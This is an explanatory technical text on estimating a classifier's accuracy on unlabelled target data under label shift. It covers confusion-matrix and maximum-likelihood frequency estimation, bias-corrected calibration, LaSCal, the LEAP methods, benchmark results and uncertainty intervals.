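Under label shift, target accuracy is $\sum_y q_y a_y$. Developers can measure the class accuracies $a_y$ on labelled source data. They can estimate the target's class frequencies $q_y$ from unlabelled target data, because a model usually predicts a class more often when that class becomes more common. They can then weight the class accuracies by the estimated frequencies, or use the frequencies to adjust the model's probabilities before averaging them.

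### Class frequencies from the confusion matrix

Let $r_j$ again be the share of target inputs that the model predicts as class j. Under label shift, $r_j = \sum_y M_{jy}\, q_y$. These are K linear equations in which only the K class frequencies are unknown, so

$$\hat q = M^{-1} r, \qquad \hat A = \sum_y \hat q_y\, a_y$$

Lipton and colleagues call this way of estimating q "black box shift estimation". Researchers in quantification, the study of how to estimate class frequencies in unlabelled data, already knew it as "adjusted classify and count". It uses only the predicted classes, so it works even if the model's probabilities are biased or uncalibrated.

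With two classes the solution is

$$\hat q_1 = \frac{r_1 - M_{10}}{M_{11} - M_{10}}$$

In the two-score example, $M_{11}$ is 9/13, or 0.692, and $M_{10}$ is 1/37, or 0.027. When half of the target belongs to class 1, the model predicts class 1 for 36.0% of inputs. The formula gives the correct share of class 1, (0.360 − 0.027)/(0.692 − 0.027) = 0.50, whereas counting predictions would give 0.36. The estimated accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.692 + 0.5 × 0.973 = 0.833, which is also correct.

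The average of the values $b_j$ from the previous section gives the same number. Those values solve $M^\top b = a$, so

$$\sum_y a_y\, \hat q_y = a^\top M^{-1} r = b^\top r$$

Computing the frequencies explicitly lets developers inspect them. If the estimated share of an ordinary clinic's patients with pneumonia is 50%, or −5%, something is wrong.

The accuracy estimate is often more precise than the frequency estimate it is based on. In the example, with 100 target inputs, $r_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.048, so $\hat q_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.072. But accuracy changes by only 0.281 as $q_1$ goes from 0 to 1, so the estimated accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.020.

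### Class frequencies by maximum likelihood

The confusion matrix treats a prediction with confidence 0.51 like one with confidence 0.99. Saerens and colleagues proposed an algorithm in 2002 that uses the probabilities themselves. It starts from the source frequencies and repeats two steps. The first adjusts the probabilities of each target input to the current estimate of q:

$$f^{q}_k(x) = \frac{(q_k/p_k)\, f_k(x)}{\sum_j (q_j/p_j)\, f_j(x)}$$

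The second step averages the adjusted probabilities over the target data and uses the result as the new estimate of q. This procedure is a form of expectation-maximisation, a general method for finding the parameters that make the observed data most likely.

Suppose class 1 makes up 80% of the target in the two-score example. The estimate of its frequency starts at 0.26, moves to 0.55, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.75 in the first four rounds, and then approaches 0.80. Stopping after one round, which only averages the original probabilities, would leave the estimate at 0.55, far below the true frequency.

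The algorithm maximises the log-likelihood

$$\ell(q) = \sum_i \log \sum_k \frac{q_k}{p_k}\, f_k(x_i)$$

over the target inputs $x_i$. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that this function is concave, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum. The maximum need not be unique, however. For the constant predictor, $f_k$ equals $p_k$ on every input, the inner sum is always 1, and all class frequencies are equally likely.

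### Averaging the adjusted probabilities

The adjusted probabilities also give an estimate of accuracy. If the model is fully calibrated on the source, Bayes' rule makes $f^q$ fully calibrated on the target:

$$Q\bigl(Y = k \mid f(X)\bigr) = f^{q}_k(X)$$

The predicted class depends only on f(X), so the probability that the prediction is correct is the adjusted probability of that class. Averaged over m target inputs, this gives

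$$\hat A = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} f^{q}_{\hat y_i}(x_i)$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the class that the deployed model predicted.

Averaging the largest adjusted probability instead, as the usual definition of confidence suggests, can change the estimate. In the two-score example, it does so when class 1 is 80% of the target but not when it is half.

| Share of class 1 in the target | 0.50 | 0.80 |
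|---|---|---|
| Adjusted probability of class 1 at score 0.9 | 0.962 | 0.990 |
| Adjusted probability of class 1 at score 0.1 | 0.240 | 0.558 |
| Average for the deployed model's predictions | 0.833 | 0.748 |
| Average of the largest adjusted probability | 0.833 | 0.800 |
| True accuracy of the deployed model | 0.833 | 0.748 |

When class 1 makes up 80% of the target, an input with score 0.1 is more likely than not to belong to class 1, but the deployed model still predicts class 0 for it. The average of the maxima, 0.800, is the accuracy of a different classifier, one that predicts the class with the largest adjusted probability. Here that classifier predicts class 1 for every input and is right 80% of the time. The two averages differ once class 1 exceeds about 76% of the target, where the adjustment first changes a prediction. The average of the maxima is never the smaller of the two,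 so using it by mistake can overestimate the deployed model's accuracy.

The mistake can be large on real data. On CIFAR-10 with strongly changed class frequencies, the adjusted predictions of Alexandari and colleagues were a median of about six percentage points more accurate than the original ones. On photographs of the retina, graded for damage from diabetes, the gain was almost five points when the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%. Developers get these gains only if they switch to the adjusted predictions. If they keep the old predictions but average the new maxima, their accuracy estimate includes gains that the predictions don't have.

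### Why the probabilities must be right for every class

Confidence calibration on the source is not enough for this method. Suppose a model predicts class 1 for half of the source inputs and class 0 for the other half, always with confidence 0.8. It is right on 70% of its class 1 predictions and 90% of its class 0 predictions. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence, so temperature scaling would leave it unchanged. But its average probability for class 1 is 0.5, while class 1 makes up only 40% of the source.

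If class 1 grows to 70% and developers know this exactly, the adjusted probabilities give an estimated accuracy of 0.808. The true accuracy is 0.838, which developers could have calculated by weighting the class accuracies of 0.875 and 0.75 by the new class frequencies.

Estimating the frequencies with the same probabilities can be much worse. If nothing has shifted, the maximum-likelihood algorithm should return class 1's source share of 0.40, but it returns 0.70. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the algorithm returns its starting point on unshifted data only if $p_k$ in the formula is the model's average probability for class k on the source, not the share of labels. With the average probability of 0.5 in place of the label share of 0.4, the algorithm correctly estimates no change. This substitution guarantees the right answer only when nothing has shifted. When class 1 grows to 70%,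 the corrected algorithm estimates that the class has become 1.63 times as common instead of 1.75, and the accuracy estimate is 0.80.

A better remedy is to remove the bias from the probabilities. Alexandari and colleagues propose *bias-corrected temperature scaling*, which adds a constant for each class to the scaled logits:

$$\frac{z_k}{T} + b_k$$

where $b_k$ is a fitted bias, not one of the values $b_j$ above. As with vector scaling, fitting the biases by likelihood makes the average probability of each class match its frequency in the source data. In the example, a temperature of 0.91 and a reduction of 0.67 in the log-odds of class 1 turn the scores of 0.8 and 0.2 into the correct 0.7 and 0.1. Both the frequency estimate and the accuracy estimate are then exact.

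Alexandari and colleagues measured the effect on estimates of the weights $q_y/p_y$. The table gives the median, over repeated trials, of the mean squared error across classes. Class frequencies changed strongly in the CIFAR targets, and in the retina data the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%. The labelled and unlabelled samples each had 8,000 images for CIFAR-10, 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and 1,500 for the retina data.

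| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix of predicted classes | 0.00125 | 0.587 | 0.049 |
| Confusion matrix of average probabilities | 0.00092 | 0.443 | 0.026 |
| Maximum likelihood, uncorrected | 0.00795 | 1.716 | 0.057 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.305 | 0.053 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature and biases | 0.00022 | 0.116 | 0.010 |
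| Maximum likelihood, vector scaling | 0.00020 | 0.086 | 0.010 |

With uncorrected probabilities, maximum likelihood did worse than the confusion matrix on all three datasets. Temperature scaling alone hardly helped on CIFAR-10, but adding the class biases cut the error by a factor of about 30. Using probabilities instead of predicted classes also improved the confusion-matrix estimate.

Maximum likelihood was not always the most accurate method. When the class frequencies in CIFAR-100 changed only mildly, a confusion-matrix method with a penalty on large weight changes had a slightly smaller error (0.074) than maximum likelihood after vector scaling (0.090). With only 500 retina images and healthy eyes at 50%, the biases did not help. All these figures measure error in the class weights, which are an input to the accuracy estimate, and not error in the estimate itself.

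### Calibrating on the target without labels

Another approach chooses the temperature on the target itself. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal*, estimate the class-wise calibration error on unlabelled target data and choose the temperature that minimises it. Under label shift, the true probability of class k at a given score is

$$Q\bigl(Y = k \mid f_k(X) = s\bigr) = \frac{q_k}{p_k} \cdot \frac{P\bigl(f_k(X) = s,\ Y = k\bigr)}{Q\bigl(f_k(X) = s\bigr)}$$

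The numerator of the second fraction comes from labelled source data, the denominator from unlabelled target data, and the weight from one of the estimators above.

LaSCal still has only one temperature. For the two-score model with class 1 at 80%, the best temperature under a squared-error criterion is about 2.0, which lowers every confidence from 0.9 to 0.748. Mean confidence then equals accuracy on this target, but predictions of class 1 remain underconfident by 24 percentage points and predictions of class 0 overconfident by 31. The temperature would also have to change again for a target with other class frequencies.

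Mean confidence is correct in this case because every input has the same confidence. In general, a small class-wise error doesn't guarantee that mean confidence will be correct. Popordanoska and colleagues report their most striking result on CIFAR-100, with an imbalanced source and a balanced target. LaSCal reduced the class-wise error, summed over classes and multiplied by 100, to 5.9 on average, compared with 28.5 for temperature scaling on the source. LaSCal's temperatures were also much higher than those of other methods, and the researchers suspected that the optimisation procedure was the cause.

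There may be a simpler reason. As the temperature grows, every probability approaches 1/100, the frequency of each class in the balanced target, so the class-wise error goes to zero while mean confidence falls to 1% regardless of accuracy. This is less of a concern on the other three datasets, where LaSCal was about as good as the best competing method.

### Solving for the whole table

LEAP, whose scaled table appeared in connection with the error formula, is really a family of methods. Its unknowns are the shares $u_{jy}$ of target inputs that belong to class y and that the model predicts as class j. Volpi and colleagues collect everything known about this table under label shift:

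$$\sum_{j,y} u_{jy} = 1, \qquad \sum_y u_{jy} = r_j, \qquad \frac{u_{jy}}{\sum_i u_{iy}} = M_{jy}, \qquad \sum_j u_{jy} = \hat q_y$$

The table's entries sum to one, its row sums match the observed frequencies of the predictions, its column sums match the estimated class frequencies, and the model makes each kind of mistake at its usual rate within each class. These constraints give $(K+1)^2$ equations for $K^2$ unknowns. The diagonal entries of the solution sum to the accuracy, and other measures, such as precision, can be computed from the same table.

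If every number were exact, any sufficient selection of equations would give the same table. With an imperfect $\hat q$, the selection matters. S-LEAP relies on the mistake rates and frequencies, which gives $\sum_y \hat q_y a_y$. The original LEAP solves a selection of $K^2$ equations from all four groups. With two classes, it gives

$$\hat A = 1 + \hat q_1\,(2a_1 - 1) - r_1$$

Swapping the roles of the classes gives a third formula. If the frequency estimate for the two-score model is too high by 0.10, S-LEAP underestimates accuracy by 2.8 points, the formula above overestimates it by 3.8 points, and the third formula underestimates it by 9.5 points. O-LEAP avoids choosing arbitrarily among these formulas by keeping all the equations and finding the table that minimizes the sum of their squared violations.

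With two classes, the three formulas agree when $\hat q$ comes from the confusion matrix, because the estimated frequencies then fit the observed predictions exactly. Volpi and colleagues obtained better results with KDEy, which fits a smooth density for each class to the probabilities from a separate classifier, then finds the mixture of these densities closest to the target.

### Tests against other estimators

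*A Simple Method for Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Prior Probability Shift*, an earlier conference paper by Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, compares the original LEAP with DoC and ATC on 29 two-class tabular datasets. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 target samples of 100 cases each, with class frequencies chosen uniformly at random. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

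| Classifier | Source accuracy | ATC | DoC | LEAP, confusion matrix | LEAP, KDEy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10.8 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 13.2 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Support vector machine | 17.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Neural network | 8.7 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

LEAP with KDEy had the smallest average error for every classifier, but its lead over DoC was only 0.4 to 1.3 points. Some of the error is unavoidable, because a classifier with an expected accuracy of 80% will typically score about three points above or below that on a sample of 100 cases.

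DoC's good results are unsurprising because these tests used its regression version, which can be exact for two classes. For nearest neighbours, ATC did worse than assuming that accuracy had not changed.

Errors on some individual datasets were much larger than the averages. On a sonar dataset with logistic regression, LEAP with KDEy had an error of 11.3 points, the same as source accuracy, while DoC had an error of 7.0. On haberman with a support vector machine, LEAP with KDEy had an error of 23.6 points and DoC 9.0. In preliminary tests on 21 datasets with more than two classes, Volpi and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the methods, including source accuracy.

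The 2025 journal paper by Volpi and colleagues added 24 datasets with more than two classes, the S-LEAP and O-LEAP versions, and more competing methods. In both the two-class and multiclass experiments, O-LEAP had the lowest average errors and was most often the best method or statistically tied with the best. DoC was clearly the strongest competitor, particularly with more than two classes.

One competitor uses LaSCal to calibrate confidences on the target, then averages them with an estimator by Kivimäki and colleagues, which requires that calibration. With two classes, its error and ATC's grew with the size of the shift, while the errors of DoC and the LEAP methods stayed fairly stable. Small target samples are a likely reason the competitor's error grew. Each had 100 cases, but Popordanoska and colleagues needed around 4,000 to estimate calibration error accurately. The comparison is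 therefore weak evidence of how well averaging calibrated confidences works on large targets.

With more than two classes, every method, including LEAP, got worse under large shifts. When the class frequencies had barely changed, source accuracy often beat all the other methods, because estimating such a small change mostly adds noise.

Replacing KDEy's estimates with the true class frequencies improved O-LEAP only a little, but replacing them with a plain count of predictions made it much worse. O-LEAP also improved steadily with more target data, while DoC often stopped improving after a certain sample size. On the largest dataset, poker hands, DoC was still more accurate than O-LEAP with large samples.

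Moreo proved that calibration and accuracy estimation are equivalent, and this equivalence extends to estimating class frequencies. For example, a perfect frequency estimator applied only to inputs predicted as class 1 would return the precision of those predictions. Applying it to each group of inputs with the same score would calibrate the model.

Real estimators are harder to transfer between problems. In the two-score example, the confusion matrix recovers the class frequencies of the whole target, but all scores within one predicted class are the same, which leaves no information for estimating precision. Moreo nevertheless adapted established methods from each field to the other two problems and found that they were often competitive with dedicated methods and sometimes better.

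### Uncertainty intervals

An accuracy estimate is more useful with an interval around it. For the confusion-matrix estimate with two classes, a standard approximation to the variance is

$$\delta^2\, \frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{m} + q_1^2 (1+\delta)^2\, \frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n_1} + q_0^2 (1-\delta)^2\, \frac{a_0(1-a_0)}{n_0}, \qquad \delta = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0 + a_1 - 1}$$

for m target inputs and $n_y$ labelled source examples of class y. The first term comes from the target sample and the other two from the measured class accuracies.

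In the two-score model with $q_1 = 0.5$, 500 target inputs and 500 labelled source examples (130 of them in class 1), the target sample contributes a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the class 1 source examples contribute 2.9. A 95% interval that ignored the source term would extend 1.8 points to each side instead of about 5.9, and would contain the expected accuracy only about 44% of the time.

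Volpi and colleagues found a similar problem in 2025 when they resampled target samples of 500 cases to obtain intervals for O-LEAP and DoC. Both methods' intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. O-LEAP's were narrower but missed more often. Resampling the target does not account for errors in the confusion matrix, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift*, propose three methods that return an interval together with the accuracy estimate. Two are built on frequency estimators and one is Bayesian. All were competitive with strong baselines, and one of the three frequently offered the best balance between an accurate estimate and a good interval. The intervals are specific to label shift, so they can't be expected to cover errors from other changes in the data.

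### Models that barely separate the classes

The quantity δ also shows when the confusion-matrix estimate becomes useless. Its denominator, $a_0 + a_1 - 1$, measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on the true class. In the two-score example, the denominator is 0.665 and δ is 0.42.

If a model recognises 10% of a rare class and 98% of a common one, the denominator is 0.08 and δ is 11, so an error of one point in $r_1$ changes the estimated accuracy by 11 points. If the rare class makes up 5% of the target, the estimate from 1,000 target inputs has a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, even with perfectly measured class accuracies. Estimating accuracy directly from 100 randomly chosen, labelled target inputs would give a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

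Something like this may have happened on a dataset for recognising parts of scanned pages. Only 2.1% of its examples were positive, so the validation set had about 40 positives. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, LEAP with the confusion matrix was off by 49.6 points, slightly more than source accuracy was. The error was 17.7 points with KDEy and 10.1 with DoC.

With more classes, a single pair of classes can make the matrix nearly singular. If a model predicts "car" for 90% of both cars and trucks, and "truck" for the rest, the target predictions show how many vehicles there are but not how many of them are trucks. The accuracy on vehicles could be anything from 10% to 90%. The confidences may still separate the two classes if trucks predicted to be cars tend to get lower scores than actual cars do, and KDEy and maximum likelihood can use this extra information.

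An ill-conditioned matrix often produces negative frequency estimates. Lipton and colleagues' method sets negative weights to zero, and a later version adds the penalty on large weight changes mentioned above. Both measures keep the estimates plausible by pulling them towards the source frequencies, so they help least when the shift is large.

### When inputs within a class change

A new scanner changes how pneumonia looks on an X-ray. The class accuracies and class gaps measured on the source are then out of date, and so is the confusion matrix. Write M′ and a′ for their values on the target. The model now predicts class j for a share $\sum_y M'_{jy} q_y$ of inputs, and the error of the confusion-matrix estimate is

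$$\sum_y q_y \Bigl[\, \sum_j b_j\,(M'_{jy} - M_{jy}) - (a'_y - a_y) \Bigr]$$

The first term in the brackets arises because developers mistake changes in the model's errors for changes in the class frequencies. The second term is the change in accuracy that the estimate omits.

These two errors can add up. In the two-score example with half of the target in class 1, suppose the new scanner lowers the accuracy on class 1 from 0.69 to 0.59. True accuracy falls from 0.833 to 0.783. The model also predicts class 1 for 31% of inputs instead of 36%, so the estimated frequency of class 1 falls from 50% to 42%. Since the model is more accurate on class 0, the estimated accuracy rises to 0.854, seven points above the true accuracy.

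Mean confidence is more likely to reflect this kind of change, because unfamiliar images may lower the model's confidence. The class accuracies measured on the source data stay the same. Combining them with target confidences doesn't solve the problem unless developers know how confidence relates to correctness on the new images.

Estimates that assume label shift can still work under some violations of that assumption. Popordanoska and colleagues also tested LaSCal on product reviews from new users and wildlife photographs from new camera locations, after changing the class frequencies as well. LaSCal had a much lower calibration error than temperature scaling fitted on the source data, even though the inputs within each class had probably changed.

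Covariate shift is a harder case, and Moreo notes that nobody had previously tested LEAP under it. In the earlier example, the two-score model gives a score of 0.9 to 56% of target inputs. If covariate shift caused this, mean confidence is still correct at 0.90, but the confusion-matrix estimate is 0.748.

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that label shift doesn't hold. Under label shift, the two-score model must predict class 1 for between 2.7% and 69.2% of inputs, whatever the class frequencies, so a share of 80% in a large sample would rule out label shift. With more varied scores, developers can also check whether any mixture of the source classes' score distributions matches the distribution of scores on the target. But the new scanner in the example would pass the first check, because the model predicts class 1 for 31% of its inputs, well within the range.

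No check on unlabelled data can catch every violation of the label-shift assumption. Volpi and colleagues restrict LEAP to label shift for this reason, and cite a result from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The result shows that labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine target accuracy only if, together with the assumptions about the shift, they also determine the probability of each label given the input on the target.

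Estimating accuracy without target labels requires some assumption. For example, two targets could contain the same inputs, with the model's predictions matching every label in the first (100% accuracy) and none in the second (0% accuracy). Any method without target labels gets the same data in both cases and must return the same estimate, which will be wrong by 50 points or more on at least one target.
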